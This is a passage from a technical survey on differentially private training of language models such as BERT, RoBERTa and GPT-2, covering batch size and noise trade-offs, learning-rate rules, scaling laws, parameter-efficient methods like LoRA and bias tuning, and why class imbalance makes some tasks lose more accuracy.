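They then ran the two best schedules at full scale with σ = 2.5 and ε of about 8. The shorter one, with batches of 32,768, reached 39.2%, against 36.1% for the longer one, with batches of 16,384. Using fewer, less noisy updates therefore helped up to a point, but halving their number again lowered accuracy by much more than the previous cut had raised it. These models were trained from scratch. A pretrained model starts closer to a solution and may need fewer updates, but the 197 in the SST-2 plan could still be too few.

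### Fixed ε and fixed updates

Li and colleagues also fixed the number of updates, so that a larger batch meant more epochs. Larger batches then almost always gave better results. They concluded that choosing a batch size is complicated almost entirely because a larger batch usually means fewer updates. Without that trade-off, the only drawback of a larger batch is the extra compute.

Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, explain why. They split the variance of a DP-SGD update into two parts:

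total variance = sampling variance + (σ/q)²

The formula describes an estimate of one weight's gradient, summed over the whole dataset, with C = 1. Sampling variance arises because each batch contains different examples. It always falls as q grows and reaches zero when every batch is the full dataset. The question is how the noise part, σ/q, changes with q when ε and T are fixed.

As the number of updates goes to infinity, the required noise multiplier σ provably becomes proportional to the sampling rate q, so σ/q is the same for every batch size. A larger batch requires more noise but averages it over more examples, and in this limit the two effects cancel exactly. Larger batches then help only by reducing the sampling variance.

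With a finite number of updates, their calculations showed that σ/q falls as q rises and exceeds its limit most at the smallest sampling rates. For a single update, they proved that σ/q falls if a certain condition holds. They could check that condition only numerically, but Kalinin (2024) later proved it. The limit applies after fewer updates when ε is small, because a small ε requires a large σ.

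The SST-2 plans with 1,579 updates show the same pattern. Increasing B from 128 to 1,024 cuts σ/q from 328 to 77. Increasing it further to the full dataset takes 66 times the compute and cuts σ/q only to 59. Almost all the reduction comes from increasing B until σ is no longer below 1.

A larger batch reduces both the noise variance and the sampling variance, but the importance of the sampling variance is harder to judge. Summed over all 110 million weights of BERT-base, the noise variance at B = 128 is about 300,000 times the largest possible sampling variance. But the noise spreads evenly over all directions, while the gradients concentrate in a few. If each example's clipped gradient had a component of 0.1C along one of those few directions, sampling would add about three times as much variance there as the noise does.

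Räisä and colleagues conclude that random batches save compute but do not improve accuracy at a given ε. Sampling does amplify privacy, but this allows σ to shrink at most about in proportion to q, and the smaller batch increases the noise in the average gradient by the same factor.

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) go further in *DP-RAFT* and recommend using the full dataset at every update. In their example, with 50,000 images and 100 epochs at ε = 0.01, full batches need σ = 2,561, so σ/B is 0.051. Batches of 10,000 need σ = 1,145, so σ/B is 0.114. They take this as evidence that full batches have a much better signal-to-noise ratio.

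The comparison is at fixed epochs, however, so the run with smaller batches makes five times as many updates. Its updates are noisier by a factor of √5, but averaging over five times as many removes exactly that factor, so the two runs have the same η. At such large σ, the advantage of full batches has to come from something else, such as lower sampling variance or larger steps. In their image experiments, full batches beat a separately tuned batch size of 4,096 by about 1.5 points.

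### Raising B and σ together

Sander and colleagues recommend that anyone with σ below 2 repeatedly double both the batch size and σ until σ passes 2, keeping the number of updates fixed. The noise per update stays the same, so accuracy should change little, while ε falls sharply.

Applied to the first SST-2 plan, the advice works as follows:

| B | σ | Epochs | Updates | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
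| 128 | 0.62 | 3 | 1,579 | 3 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 6 | 1,579 | about 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 5.0 | 24 | 1,579 | about 0.5 |

The first doubling cuts ε by a factor of four for twice the compute. Two more doublings quadruple the compute again and achieve little. If an ε of 3 is acceptable, it is better to hold ε there and use the extra compute to reduce the noise per update, as in the earlier table.

Sander and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the best published private runs tend to have σ between 2 and 4. Below 2, doubling both q and σ improves privacy a lot and reduces accuracy only a little. Above 4, halving both barely changes ε, leaves accuracy the same or slightly better, and halves the compute. People who search blindly over batch sizes at a fixed ε therefore tend to end up with σ between 2 and 4.

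They trained all their models on images, starting from random weights. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, accuracy stayed almost constant as B and σ grew together. On ImageNet, it fell steadily with the logarithm of the batch size. They suggest that the randomness of small batches itself helps training.

BERT shows a similar effect. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, pretrained BERT models from scratch at three fixed values of σ/B, with batches from 128 to 8,192. At the lowest value, larger batches did as well or better. At the two higher values, the smallest BERT model did better with smaller batches. At the middle value, increasing the batch size from 128 to 8,192 raised that model's training loss from 3.59 to 4.06 and lowered its accuracy at filling in masked words from 43.6% to 36.7%.

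McKenna and colleagues could not explain this effect. It persisted when they tuned the learning rate and when they switched to a separate training program with a different kind of model. In their large BERT model, it appeared only at the highest noise level. Results for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were similar throughout, so most of the loss occurs when moving from very small batches to larger ones.

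Sander and colleagues recommend tuning with small-batch runs that keep σ/B the same. To predict the accuracy of a run with B = 16,384 and σ = 2.5, they train with B = 128 and σ = 0.02, which takes 1/128 of the compute. The small-batch run has no useful privacy guarantee of its own, so it suits public data. If small batches have an advantage at equal σ/B, it will also somewhat overestimate the large-batch run's accuracy.

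By the same conversion, accuracy at a very small σ is best read as what a much larger batch might achieve with a much larger σ and a smaller ε. Faustini and colleagues' BERT reached more than 80% on SST-2 with batches of 128 and σ ≈ 0.04, where ε was too large to be useful. A run with batches of 6,400 and σ ≈ 2.1 would have the same noise per update, and its ε over the same 1,680 updates would be about 14. It would make 200 passes over the data instead of 4, with 50 times the compute. Whether it would match the accuracy is untested.

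### Choosing the learning rate

In ordinary training, people often scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the same linear scaling rule for private training at a fixed ε and a fixed number of epochs. They tested it on small images with batches from 512 to 4,096.

For DP-SGD, the rule follows from comparing useful and random movement, as in the previous section. At learning rate λ, with an average push of s per update, the useful distance is λsT, or λsEN/B, so scaling λ with B keeps it constant. The random movement of each weight is

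λ × (σC/B) × √T

With T = EN/B and λ proportional to B, the random movement is proportional to σ/√B. It therefore stays constant only if the σ that the accountant requires grows as √B, or equivalently as √q.

Li and colleagues found that the rule broke down on E2E for sampling rates below 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004), where the required σ is larger than the square-root relationship implies. SST-2 with B = 128 has q = 0.0019, half that limit, and reaching the limit takes a B of at least 264. Starting from σ = 0.82 at B = 1,024, the square-root relationship gives σ = 0.29 at B = 128, but the accountant gives 0.62, so the noise moves the weights about twice as far as the rule assumes. Changing the learning rate cannot fix this. The limit of 2⁻⁸ comes from one dataset at one ε and is only a rough guide.

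DP-Adam needs a different learning-rate rule even where the square-root relationship holds. When noise dominates, DP-Adam divides each update by about σC/B. The useful movement over the run is proportional to λ × EN × s/(σC), which depends on B only through σ. Keeping that distance constant at fixed epochs means scaling λ with σ, which grows at most as fast as √B. Between the two three-epoch SST-2 plans, this would raise the learning rate by a third for a batch eight times larger. That increase is a lower limit, because the larger batch has less random movement and so can tolerate a higher rate. The calculation assumes a constant push, so the learning rate still needs a search.

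Work on ordinary training supports that caution. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) lists separate scaling rules for SGD and Adam, and recommends tuning at several batch sizes before comparing optimisers. McKenna and colleagues found that the best learning rate for private BERT pretraining falls only gradually as σ/B rises.

### The DP-RAFT recipe

Panda and colleagues propose a linear rule that relates the learning rate to the privacy budget ε instead of the batch size. The product r = λT, where λ is the learning rate and T is the number of updates, should grow in proportion to ε. A run that makes ten times as many updates at a tenth of the learning rate has the same r and should do about equally well.

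Their recipe, DP-RAFT, works as follows.

1. Take a model pretrained on public data, freeze it, and use its output as features.
2. Train only a linear classifier on those features, starting from zero weights.
3. Find good values of r in trials at much smaller budgets, then extend the line to the intended ε.
4. Compute the gradient on the full dataset at every update, with C = 1.
5. Use momentum, and after the last update take one more step in the direction of the running average. This costs no privacy because it uses only gradients that already contain noise.

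Panda and colleagues explain the rule by pointing out that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a constant does not change its answers. A longer total path gives larger weights, which a given amount of noise disturbs less. But at a fixed ε, the noise accumulated over the run also grows in proportion to r. With full batches, σ = √T/(√2·η), so the random movement of each weight is

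λ√T × σC/N = rC/(√2·η·N)

r must be proportional to η to keep this movement at a level the classifier can tolerate. For small budgets, η is roughly proportional to ε, which gives the linear rule. This is a simpler reason to expect the rule, and it also explains why the number of updates matters so little.

On CIFAR-10, the recipe reached 99.0% accuracy at ε = 1, the same as without privacy. Two of the largest gains in the team's tests came from initializing the classifier at zero instead of randomly (6.8 points) and from the scaling rule (4.3 points over early stopping). These figures are for linear classifiers on powerful image features, whereas fine-tuning all of BERT changes the features themselves. Scaling up all of a deep network's weights also changes its predictions.

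Panda and colleagues' text experiment used GPT-2 on Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations, and trained the full model. Larger batches and more epochs both lowered its perplexity. Their best results were well ahead of those of Li and colleagues:

| Persona-Chat perplexity (lower is better) | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 24.59 | 23.57 | 18.52 |
| Panda and colleagues | 17.91 | 17.27 | 13.37 |

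However, the new non-private model improved just as much. In both rows, perplexity at ε = 3 is about a third higher than without privacy. The improvement may therefore come more from a better general set-up than from better handling of noise.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources used to train it. For private training, McKenna and colleagues fitted one to BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, trained with DP-Adam on BERT's original text for up to 128,000 updates. They measured the loss at 18 values of σ/B, always with actual batches of 1,024. They then used a privacy accountant to find which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size produce each σ/B, so they could estimate the loss for very large batches without running them.

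Their main finding is that compute, ε and the amount of data have to grow together. With 100 million examples and ε = 1, more compute stopped helping at about 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, depending on how close to the best loss one wants to be. Training without differential privacy shows no such ceiling at this scale. Raising ε alone also helps little when the batch is small.

Some of their best configurations at ε = 4 were:

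| Examples | Batch size | Updates | Sampling rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,100 | 1,800 | 4.1% | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 2.3% | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.2% | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 0.9% | 1.66 |

Batch size had the strongest effect of the settings tested. The best batches are a few per cent of the dataset, far above the 0.2% that B = 128 gives on SST-2. Many other combinations of settings came within 1% of the best loss, so the exact numbers matter less than their scale. The top row is closest to SST-2 in size, and its loss shows that 100,000 private examples are far too few to pretrain a language model.

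McKenna and colleagues also cite a rule that larger batches stop helping at about B = N√(ε/T). For SST-2 with ε = 3 and 1,579 updates, that is about 2,900, or 69 epochs. The corresponding σ is between 2.5 and 3, in the middle of the range that Sander and colleagues recommend. Both recommendations correspond to the point where σ/q levels off.

Both concern the end of the useful range, and few people fine-tuning BERT can or should train for 69 epochs. With less compute, the SST-2 table suggests using any extra compute first to reach a batch of about 1,000 with several hundred updates or more. McKenna and colleagues studied only pretraining and left the scaling laws of fine-tuning open. They also warn that runs with equal ε can differ in how well they resist attacks, so accuracy should not be the only basis for choosing a batch size.

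Google used a refined version of these laws to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences, 100,000 updates and σ = 0.614, for ε of at most 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. The predicted final loss was within 1% of the actual value. The team found the best learning rate for each set-up by training with seven rates and fitting a parabola to the results. They also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens, which saved compute and so allowed larger batches.

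VaultGemma's σ is almost the same as in the SST-2 plan with B = 128, and its ε is close, but its σ/B is about 4,000 times smaller. This is possible because its dataset is so large. Its 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, so even a batch of half a million is only about 0.004% of the data. At such a low sampling rate, a σ of 0.6 is enough to give a small ε. A bigger batch with a bigger σ would improve the trade-off further, as Sander and colleagues advise, but at this scale compute limits the batch size.

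On standard tests, VaultGemma roughly matches the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 from 2019, ahead on some and behind on others. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct factual statements in text the models wrote. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, compared with 28% for GPT-2 and 52% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and GPT-2 scored 39.1%.

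## Does training fewer parameters reduce the loss?

Larger batches and longer runs make DP-SGD's noise less harmful, but freezing most of the model appears to do so with less compute. The length of the noise in an update is proportional to √p, where p is the number of trained weights, so training 1% of the weights makes the noise a tenth as long at the same σ. Yu and colleagues used σ = 0.65 and batches of 2,000 on MNLI. With these settings, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, would add noise about 6 times as long as the clipping norm C to every update. They trained less than 1% as many weights, which reduced the noise to about 0.6 times C.

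Yu and colleagues also argue that adding noise to every weight can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining, especially when there is little private data to correct the damage. If only a small set of weights is trained, noise can move the model only in the directions those weights control. Freezing the other weights does not necessarily shrink the signal much. DP-SGD clips the gradient over the trained weights alone, so if that gradient is longer than C, it still has length C after clipping.

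The drawback is that a mostly frozen model may be unable to learn the task well. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, put both effects into one bound on the loss after a single update:

expected loss ≤ current loss − λG + (βλ²/2)(‖g‖² + pσ²C²)

Here λ is the learning rate, g is the clipped gradient on the trained weights, G measures how well g matches the true gradient on those weights, and β is the largest curvature of the loss. The formula leaves out the division by batch size. Freezing layers lowers p, but it can also lower G. The bound probably overstates the benefit of a small p, because it treats noise in a flat direction as if it raised the loss as much as noise in the most curved direction.

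Li and colleagues tested whether smaller pretrained models do better under privacy and whether methods that train few weights beat full fine-tuning, as the √p argument predicts. They found that neither was necessarily true. They tuned the settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the larger ones, so the tuning did not favour the larger models.

### How the methods choose what to train

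| Method | What it trains | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | the new classification matrix | 1,536 in BERT-base, for two categories |
| Last layers | the top few blocks of the network | about 11% of the smallest GPT-2, for two blocks |
| Bias terms (BiTFiT) | the constants that layers add to their outputs | 0.08% of RoBERTa-large |
| LoRA | two thin matrices beside each large one | 0.94% of RoBERTa-large |
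| Adapters | small new layers inside each block | 1.4% of RoBERTa-large |
| Prefixes | a small network that generates extra vectors to place before the text | about 8% of the smallest GPT-2 |
| RGP | every weight, through a compressed gradient | 100% |

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + LR, where W stays frozen and L and R are new. A 768 × 768 W has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 4, L is 768 × 4 and R is 4 × 768, so together they have 6,144. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, and LoRA usually changes two matrices in each, which gives 147,456 trained weights out of about 125 million. The product LR starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

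Reparametrised gradient perturbation (RGP), an earlier method from 2021, splits every weight matrix into a low-rank product and a remainder at each update. It computes and clips the gradient of the product only, adds noise to it, and converts the result into an update for the whole matrix. Each update therefore contains little noise, but the low-rank directions change between updates, and Yu and colleagues found that the accumulated change was no longer low-rank. LoRA trains the same L and R throughout, which is simpler and uses about a third less memory.

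### LoRA on sentence classification

Yu and colleagues ran private LoRA on RoBERTa-large at three privacy levels, always with batches of 2,000 and 20 epochs. The column without privacy is for full fine-tuning:

| Task | No privacy | ε = 6.7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2% | 87.8% (σ = 0.65) | 87.4% (σ = 0.91) | 86.8% (σ = 1.88) |
| SST-2 | 96.4% | 95.3% (σ = 0.92) | 94.1% (σ = 1.52) | 93.1% (σ = 3.63) |
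| QNLI | 94.7% | 90.8% (σ = 0.83) | 89.9% (σ = 1.29) | 88.0% (σ = 3.01) |
| QQP | 92.2% | 87.4% (σ = 0.66) | 86.8% (σ = 0.93) | 85.2% (σ = 1.88) |

Roughly tripling or quadrupling σ led to a loss of 1.0 to 2.8 points. Li, Xu and Dras saw BERT-base collapse between σ = 0.1 and 0.3, but no similar collapse occurred here. The model, batch size and training method all differ, so the contrast cannot be attributed entirely to LoRA.

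LoRA also seems easy to tune. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, Yu and colleagues varied the clipping norm from 0.1 to 10 and the batch size from 200 to 4,000, with the number of updates fixed. The best and worst accuracies were only 2 points apart.

### The mixed-precision bug

The same paper initially reported that private LoRA on RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2% over the four tasks, while private full fine-tuning averaged 68.5%. Most of that gap came from the set-up, including low-precision arithmetic.

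Mixed-precision training stores some numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 to save time. Very small gradients would round to zero in 16 bits, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor K before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by K. A private run must also multiply the clipping norm and the noise by K. Li and colleagues found that the code released with the RGP paper did not do this.

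Suppose the clipping norm C is 1, the scaling factor K is 1,024, and two examples have gradients of length 2 and 0.05. Correct code shortens the first to 1 and leaves the second alone. The faulty code clips the gradients after K has enlarged them to 2,048 and 51, so both are shortened to 1, and dividing by K then reduces both to about 0.001. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so the privacy guarantee still holds. But the run behaves as if C were about a thousand times smaller, and this effective clipping norm shifts as K changes during training. Although Adam adjusts its step sizes automatically, the faulty version usually gave different results from full precision even with Adam. After Li and colleagues fixed the bug, the RGP code gave full fine-tuning results on SST-2 similar to their own.

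Yu and colleagues then reran their own methods in full precision, with larger batches for the larger datasets. LoRA on RoBERTa-base rose by one point to 88.2%. For full fine-tuning they used Li and colleagues' figures, which average 85.0%, so LoRA's lead shrank from 19 points to 3.

The results for RoBERTa-large were similar. The table adds the version of full fine-tuning that rewords each task as filling in a blank:

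| Private method, RoBERTa-large | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new classification layer | 86.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, fill in the blank | 87.1% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Adapters | 88.6% | 94.5% | 87.8% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| LoRA | 89.0% | 95.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

The full fine-tuning rows used ε = 8 by Rényi accounting, which is 6.7 to 7.2 by the numerical method Yu and colleagues used to get ε = 6.7 for LoRA. The privacy levels are close, but the training differed. Rewording the task for full fine-tuning cuts LoRA's lead from 2.7 points to 1.4, and LoRA might gain from rewording too. On SST-2, where LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning with a new layer is largest, Yu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and Li and colleagues for 3. Li and colleagues also took most of their settings from a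 text-generation task and warned that their classification results might be far from optimal. LoRA probably has a small real advantage here, but we can't tell from these runs how much of it comes from training fewer weights.

Training fewer parameters saves memory and time more clearly than it reduces the loss. For RoBERTa-large on SST-2, Yu and colleagues measured 27.9 GB of memory and 715 seconds per epoch for private full fine-tuning, compared with 6.1 GB and 271 seconds for LoRA. Ghost clipping narrows the memory gap.

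### Training only the bias terms

Bu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who also proposed automatic clipping, made a closer comparison in *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*. They used the same fill-in-the-blank wording, batch sizes and number of epochs for both methods, and changed only the learning rate, which was ten times higher for bias terms (0.005 against 0.0005).

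| Model | Weights trained | Privacy | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | all | none | 94.5% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | all | ε = 8 | 92.1% | 87.9% | 83.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | all | ε = 3 | 91.9% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | bias terms | none | 93.5% | 87.3% | 83.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | bias terms | ε = 8 | 92.4% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | bias terms | ε = 3 | 92.2% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
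| RoBERTa-large | all | none | 96.2% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | all | ε = 8 | 93.8% | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | all | ε = 3 | 93.0% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | bias terms | none | 95.5% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | bias terms | ε = 8 | 94.5% | 91.1% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | bias terms | ε = 3 | 94.5% | 90.7% | 87.2% |

Privacy costs less when only the bias terms change. RoBERTa-base loses 3.4 points on MNLI between no privacy and ε = 3 under full fine-tuning, and 0.9 points under bias training. But bias training starts 2.5 points lower, so both methods end at 82.5%. On RoBERTa-large, bias training gives up less at the start and finishes ahead on SST-2 and MNLI by 0.7 to 1.5 points. On QQP the two methods were within a point of each other at every privacy level. (The main comparison in the paper is headed ε = 8, but its LoRA, adapter and RGP columns come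 from Yu and colleagues, who reported ε = 6.7 with a tighter accountant.)

Freezing still more of the model reduces accuracy. When Bu and colleagues trained only the output layer of RoBERTa-base, it scored 87.2% on SST-2 and 77.3% on QNLI, about 5 and 10 points below private bias training. This is consistent with the modest scores Faustini and colleagues got when they trained only the top layers of BERT and GPT-2, even at very low noise.

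Yang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large at ε = 3 did little better than guessing on SST-2 with either a bias-only method or Yu and colleagues' method. On the same model and task at the same ε, Bu and colleagues got 94.5% with bias terms and Yu and colleagues got 94.1% with LoRA. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller δ, which by Rényi accounting requires σ of about 1.4 with their batches of 2,048. That is about the same noise per update as σ = 1.52 with batches of 2,000, where LoRA worked well. The low scores therefore probably reflect the learning rate or other settings.

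### GPT-2 on text generation

The direct evidence on GPT-2 comes from writing text, so it carries over to classification only loosely. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on E2E, the restaurant descriptions, and tuned each method separately. These are the BLEU scores:

| Method | Weights trained | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125 million | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
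| LoRA | about 0.15 million | 58.2 | 63.4 | 69.7 |
| RGP | all, through a compressed gradient | 58.5 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
| Prefixes | about 10 million | 47.8 | 49.3 | 68.8 |
| Full training from random weights | 125 million | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |

Full fine-tuning scored 3.3 BLEU points higher than LoRA at ε = 3 and about the same at ε = 8, although it trained about 800 times as many weights. Prefix-tuning was nearly as good as the other methods without privacy but far worse with it. Training only the top two blocks was worse still, scoring 26.9 BLEU at ε = 8. If the norm of the noise determined the scores, full fine-tuning should have scored lowest among the methods that start from a pretrained model.

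Li and colleagues had great difficulty using LoRA on dialogue, even when training without privacy, unless they also updated the layers that convert words to vectors and back. They recommend trying full fine-tuning first when there is enough compute.

Bu and colleagues compared training only the bias terms with full fine-tuning on three sizes of GPT-2. At ε = 3, the smallest model scored 54.8 with bias-only training and 61.3 with full fine-tuning, and the medium model scored 57.1 and 63.9. The large model, with 774 million weights, scored 65.2 with bias-only training and 64.2 with full fine-tuning. A larger pretrained model may need less change to do a new task, so freezing most of its weights does less harm.

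### Larger pretrained models

Yu and colleagues found that noise hurt larger models less, although the √p argument predicts the opposite. On MNLI at ε = 6.7, private LoRA lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for RoBERTa-base and 2.4 for RoBERTa-large. On DART, a harder task of turning table entries into sentences, private training at ε = 6.8 lowered BLEU by 5.1 points for the medium GPT-2, 4.4 for the large one and 4.3 for the 1.5-billion-weight one.

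Full fine-tuning is a more demanding test than LoRA, which trains few weights, because the noise grows with the size of the model. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 and three sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, and larger models did better on all seven tasks. With a new classification layer at ε = 3, RoBERTa-large scored 4.6 points higher than RoBERTa-base on SST-2.

A model that scores higher under privacy doesn't necessarily lose less from it, however. On Persona-Chat, private training at ε = 3 raised perplexity by about a third for both the smallest and the medium GPT-2, though the medium model's perplexity was lower. Perplexity rose by 24% for DialoGPT-medium, a version of the medium GPT-2 with further pretraining on Reddit conversations. Pretraining that matches the task seems to help more here than size does. That would also fit the results for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which lost 31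 points on MNLI at ε = 8 despite having about three times as many weights as RoBERTa-large.

### Letting the data choose the layers

People usually decide in advance which weights LoRA or bias training will change. DP-SelFT (Sha et al., May 2026) instead chooses the layers by experiment, in three stages.

1. A commercial chatbot writes candidate examples from a general prompt such as a request for a film review. Each private example then votes for the candidate most like it. The program adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the most votes and labels them by a second noisy vote. This uses ε = 0.3 of the budget.
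2. The program tries different sets of layers on these artificial examples and keeps the set with the best accuracy. During each trial it disturbs the updates by the worst possible amount for noise of the expected size, so that it favours layers that can tolerate noise. This stage uses no further budget, because it never touches the private data.
3. DP-Adam, with weight decay, trains the chosen layers on the private data. The default is 15 layers.

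Sha and colleagues tested the method with only 1,024 private examples per task, batches of 64 and 1,000 updates. Under Sander and colleagues' approximation, these settings require σ of about 10 at ε = 1 and about 2 at ε = 5. The table gives average accuracy over MNLI, QQP, SST-2 and SST-5, a version of SST-2 with five grades of sentiment. OPT-350M is a small GPT-style model from Meta.

| Method | RoBERTa-large, ε = 1 | RoBERTa-large, ε = 5 | OPT-350M, ε = 1 | OPT-350M, ε = 5 |
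|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.0% | 74.8% | 59.9% | 65.0% |
| LoRA | 71.3% | 74.9% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Attention layers only | 73.5% | 74.8% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| DP-SelFT | 74.5% | 76.1% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| DP-SelFT with LoRA | 71.4% | 76.2% | 56.4% | 59.5% |

DP-SelFT beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 to 2.4 points at equal ε. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on OPT-350M, by almost 7 points at ε = 5, so its lead on RoBERTa-large in the earlier experiments does not hold for every model.

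Some of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The scores on MNLI, QQP and SST-5 are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that each test set had 1,000 examples. At 77% accuracy, the standard error on a set of that size is 1.3 points, about as large as many of the gains on single tasks. The average gain is more convincing because it has the same sign in every setting.

Training only some layers can give lower accuracy than training them all if the layers are poorly chosen. On MNLI with RoBERTa-large at ε = 1, full fine-tuning reached 76.3% and DP-SelFT 77.0%. When Sha and colleagues chose layers by the size of their gradients, accuracy was 74.0%, and when they chose by accuracy in trials without noise, it was 67.0%. Accuracy was extremely low when they trained only a handful of layers, peaked at 15 layers, and declined gradually as they added more.

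Besides choosing layers, DP-SelFT has an advantage over its rivals because it uses the chatbot's artificial examples. Sha and colleagues tested this on MNLI at ε = 5 by letting every method train on such examples before the private data. With examples from GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.9% for plain LoRA and from 80.5% to 82.4% for DP-SelFT with LoRA, so the benefit of choosing the layers was then half a point.

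## Why do some tasks lose more than others?

At the same ε, private training lowers accuracy by a few points on some tasks and leaves the model useless on others. *One size does not fit all* (Senge, Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2022) compared five ways of training on seven datasets. These were IMDb, SNLI for sentence-pair inference, two datasets for recognising names in text, two for labelling parts of speech, and SQuAD 2.0, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or mark the question unanswerable.

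One strategy was a small recurrent network, an LSTM, without BERT. The other four used BERT-base. Two of these kept BERT frozen, with one training an LSTM on top and the other a single new layer. The third trained only the last two layers, and the fourth trained everything except the table that converts tokens to vectors. Senge and colleagues ran the strategies without privacy and at ε = 1, 2 and 5. They scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, which counts a rare class as much as a common one.

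Without privacy, training more of BERT generally gave better scores. With privacy, the best strategy depended on the task. On IMDb at ε = 1, the fully fine-tuned model labelled 24,994 of 24,999 reviews "negative". (Senge and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.46, but those predictions give 0.33.) Training only the last two layers kept macro-F1 above 0.7, and an LSTM on top of frozen BERT labelled 86% of reviews correctly. On SNLI, full fine-tuning did better than training the last two layers, getting 77% of pairs right at ε = 1 compared with 35%, which is about the same as guessing.

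Senge and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on local cues such as single words, while inference requires understanding both sentences, and that noise in BERT's upper layers destroys this understanding. But full fine-tuning adds noise to those layers too. The 35% model also labelled about 10% of pairs neutral whether or not they were, and its other answers were just as unrelated to the true labels. That looks more like a run that failed to learn than damage to one skill. When Senge and colleagues repeated the experiments with a smaller distilled model, no strategy lost much on IMDb, so the collapse is not inherent to sentiment analysis.

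### Class imbalance

Skewed classes did the most consistent harm in these experiments, partly because of clipping. Suppose 10% of the examples belong to a rare class, and a model that cannot yet tell the classes apart gives every example the same probability m of being rare. Each common example lowers the rare class's score with a gradient of size m, and each rare example raises it with a gradient of size 1 − m. In ordinary training, these gradients balance when 0.9m = 0.1(1 − m), so m = 0.1, the true share. With a clipping threshold of C = 0.1, each rare example's gradient shrinks to 0.1. The gradients then balance when 0.9m = 0.1 × 0.1, so m falls to 0.011, a ninth of the true share.

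*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an estimate of the average of two clusters settles on the larger cluster and misses the smaller one. Noise makes this worse. A batch of 32 holds only about three examples of a 10% class, so the signal that distinguishes them is weak, but the noise is no smaller.

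Accuracy can hide how much performance a model loses. On CoNLL'03, a dataset of news text with labelled names, the LSTM without BERT had an accuracy of 0.81 at ε = 1 but a macro-F1 of only 0.20. It labelled 41,021 of 41,142 ordinary words correctly, but only one of the 8,332 words that belong to names. Jana and Biemann had earlier reported almost no loss on this dataset even at ε = 0.022, which Senge and colleagues attribute to the use of accuracy as the metric.

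Fully fine-tuned BERT did better, but its losses varied widely across tasks. CoNLL'03 labels mark whether a word begins a name or continues one, but the training and test files use different conventions for this, which lowers macro-F1 even without privacy. The scores in the table therefore leave out this distinction and measure only whether BERT found the right type of name.

| Type of word | Training words | Right type, no privacy | Right type, ε = 1 |
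|---|---|---|---|
| Not part of a name | 170,524 | 99% | 99% |
| Person | 11,128 | 98% | 94% |
| Organisation | 10,025 | 92% | 50% |
| Place | 8,297 | 93% | 85% |
| Other names | 4,593 | 86% | 0% |

The share of all words labelled with the right type fell only from 98% to 93%, but the model stopped recognising the rarest type altogether. Frequency doesn't fully explain the losses, since places are rarer than organisations but lost less. In one of the part-of-speech datasets, proper nouns and auxiliary verbs are about equally common, but their F1 scores at ε = 1 were 0.16 and 0.69. There are only a few auxiliaries, such as "is" and "will", which probably makes them easier to learn despite the noise.

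On SQuAD 2.0, every private model marked almost every question unanswerable. Half of the test questions are, so they all scored about 0.5.

The same thing happens, less completely, in sentence classification. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, trained the top layers of BERT-base to detect hate speech in about 27,000 online comments, 28% of them hateful. These are averages over three seeds:

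| | No privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 77.2% |
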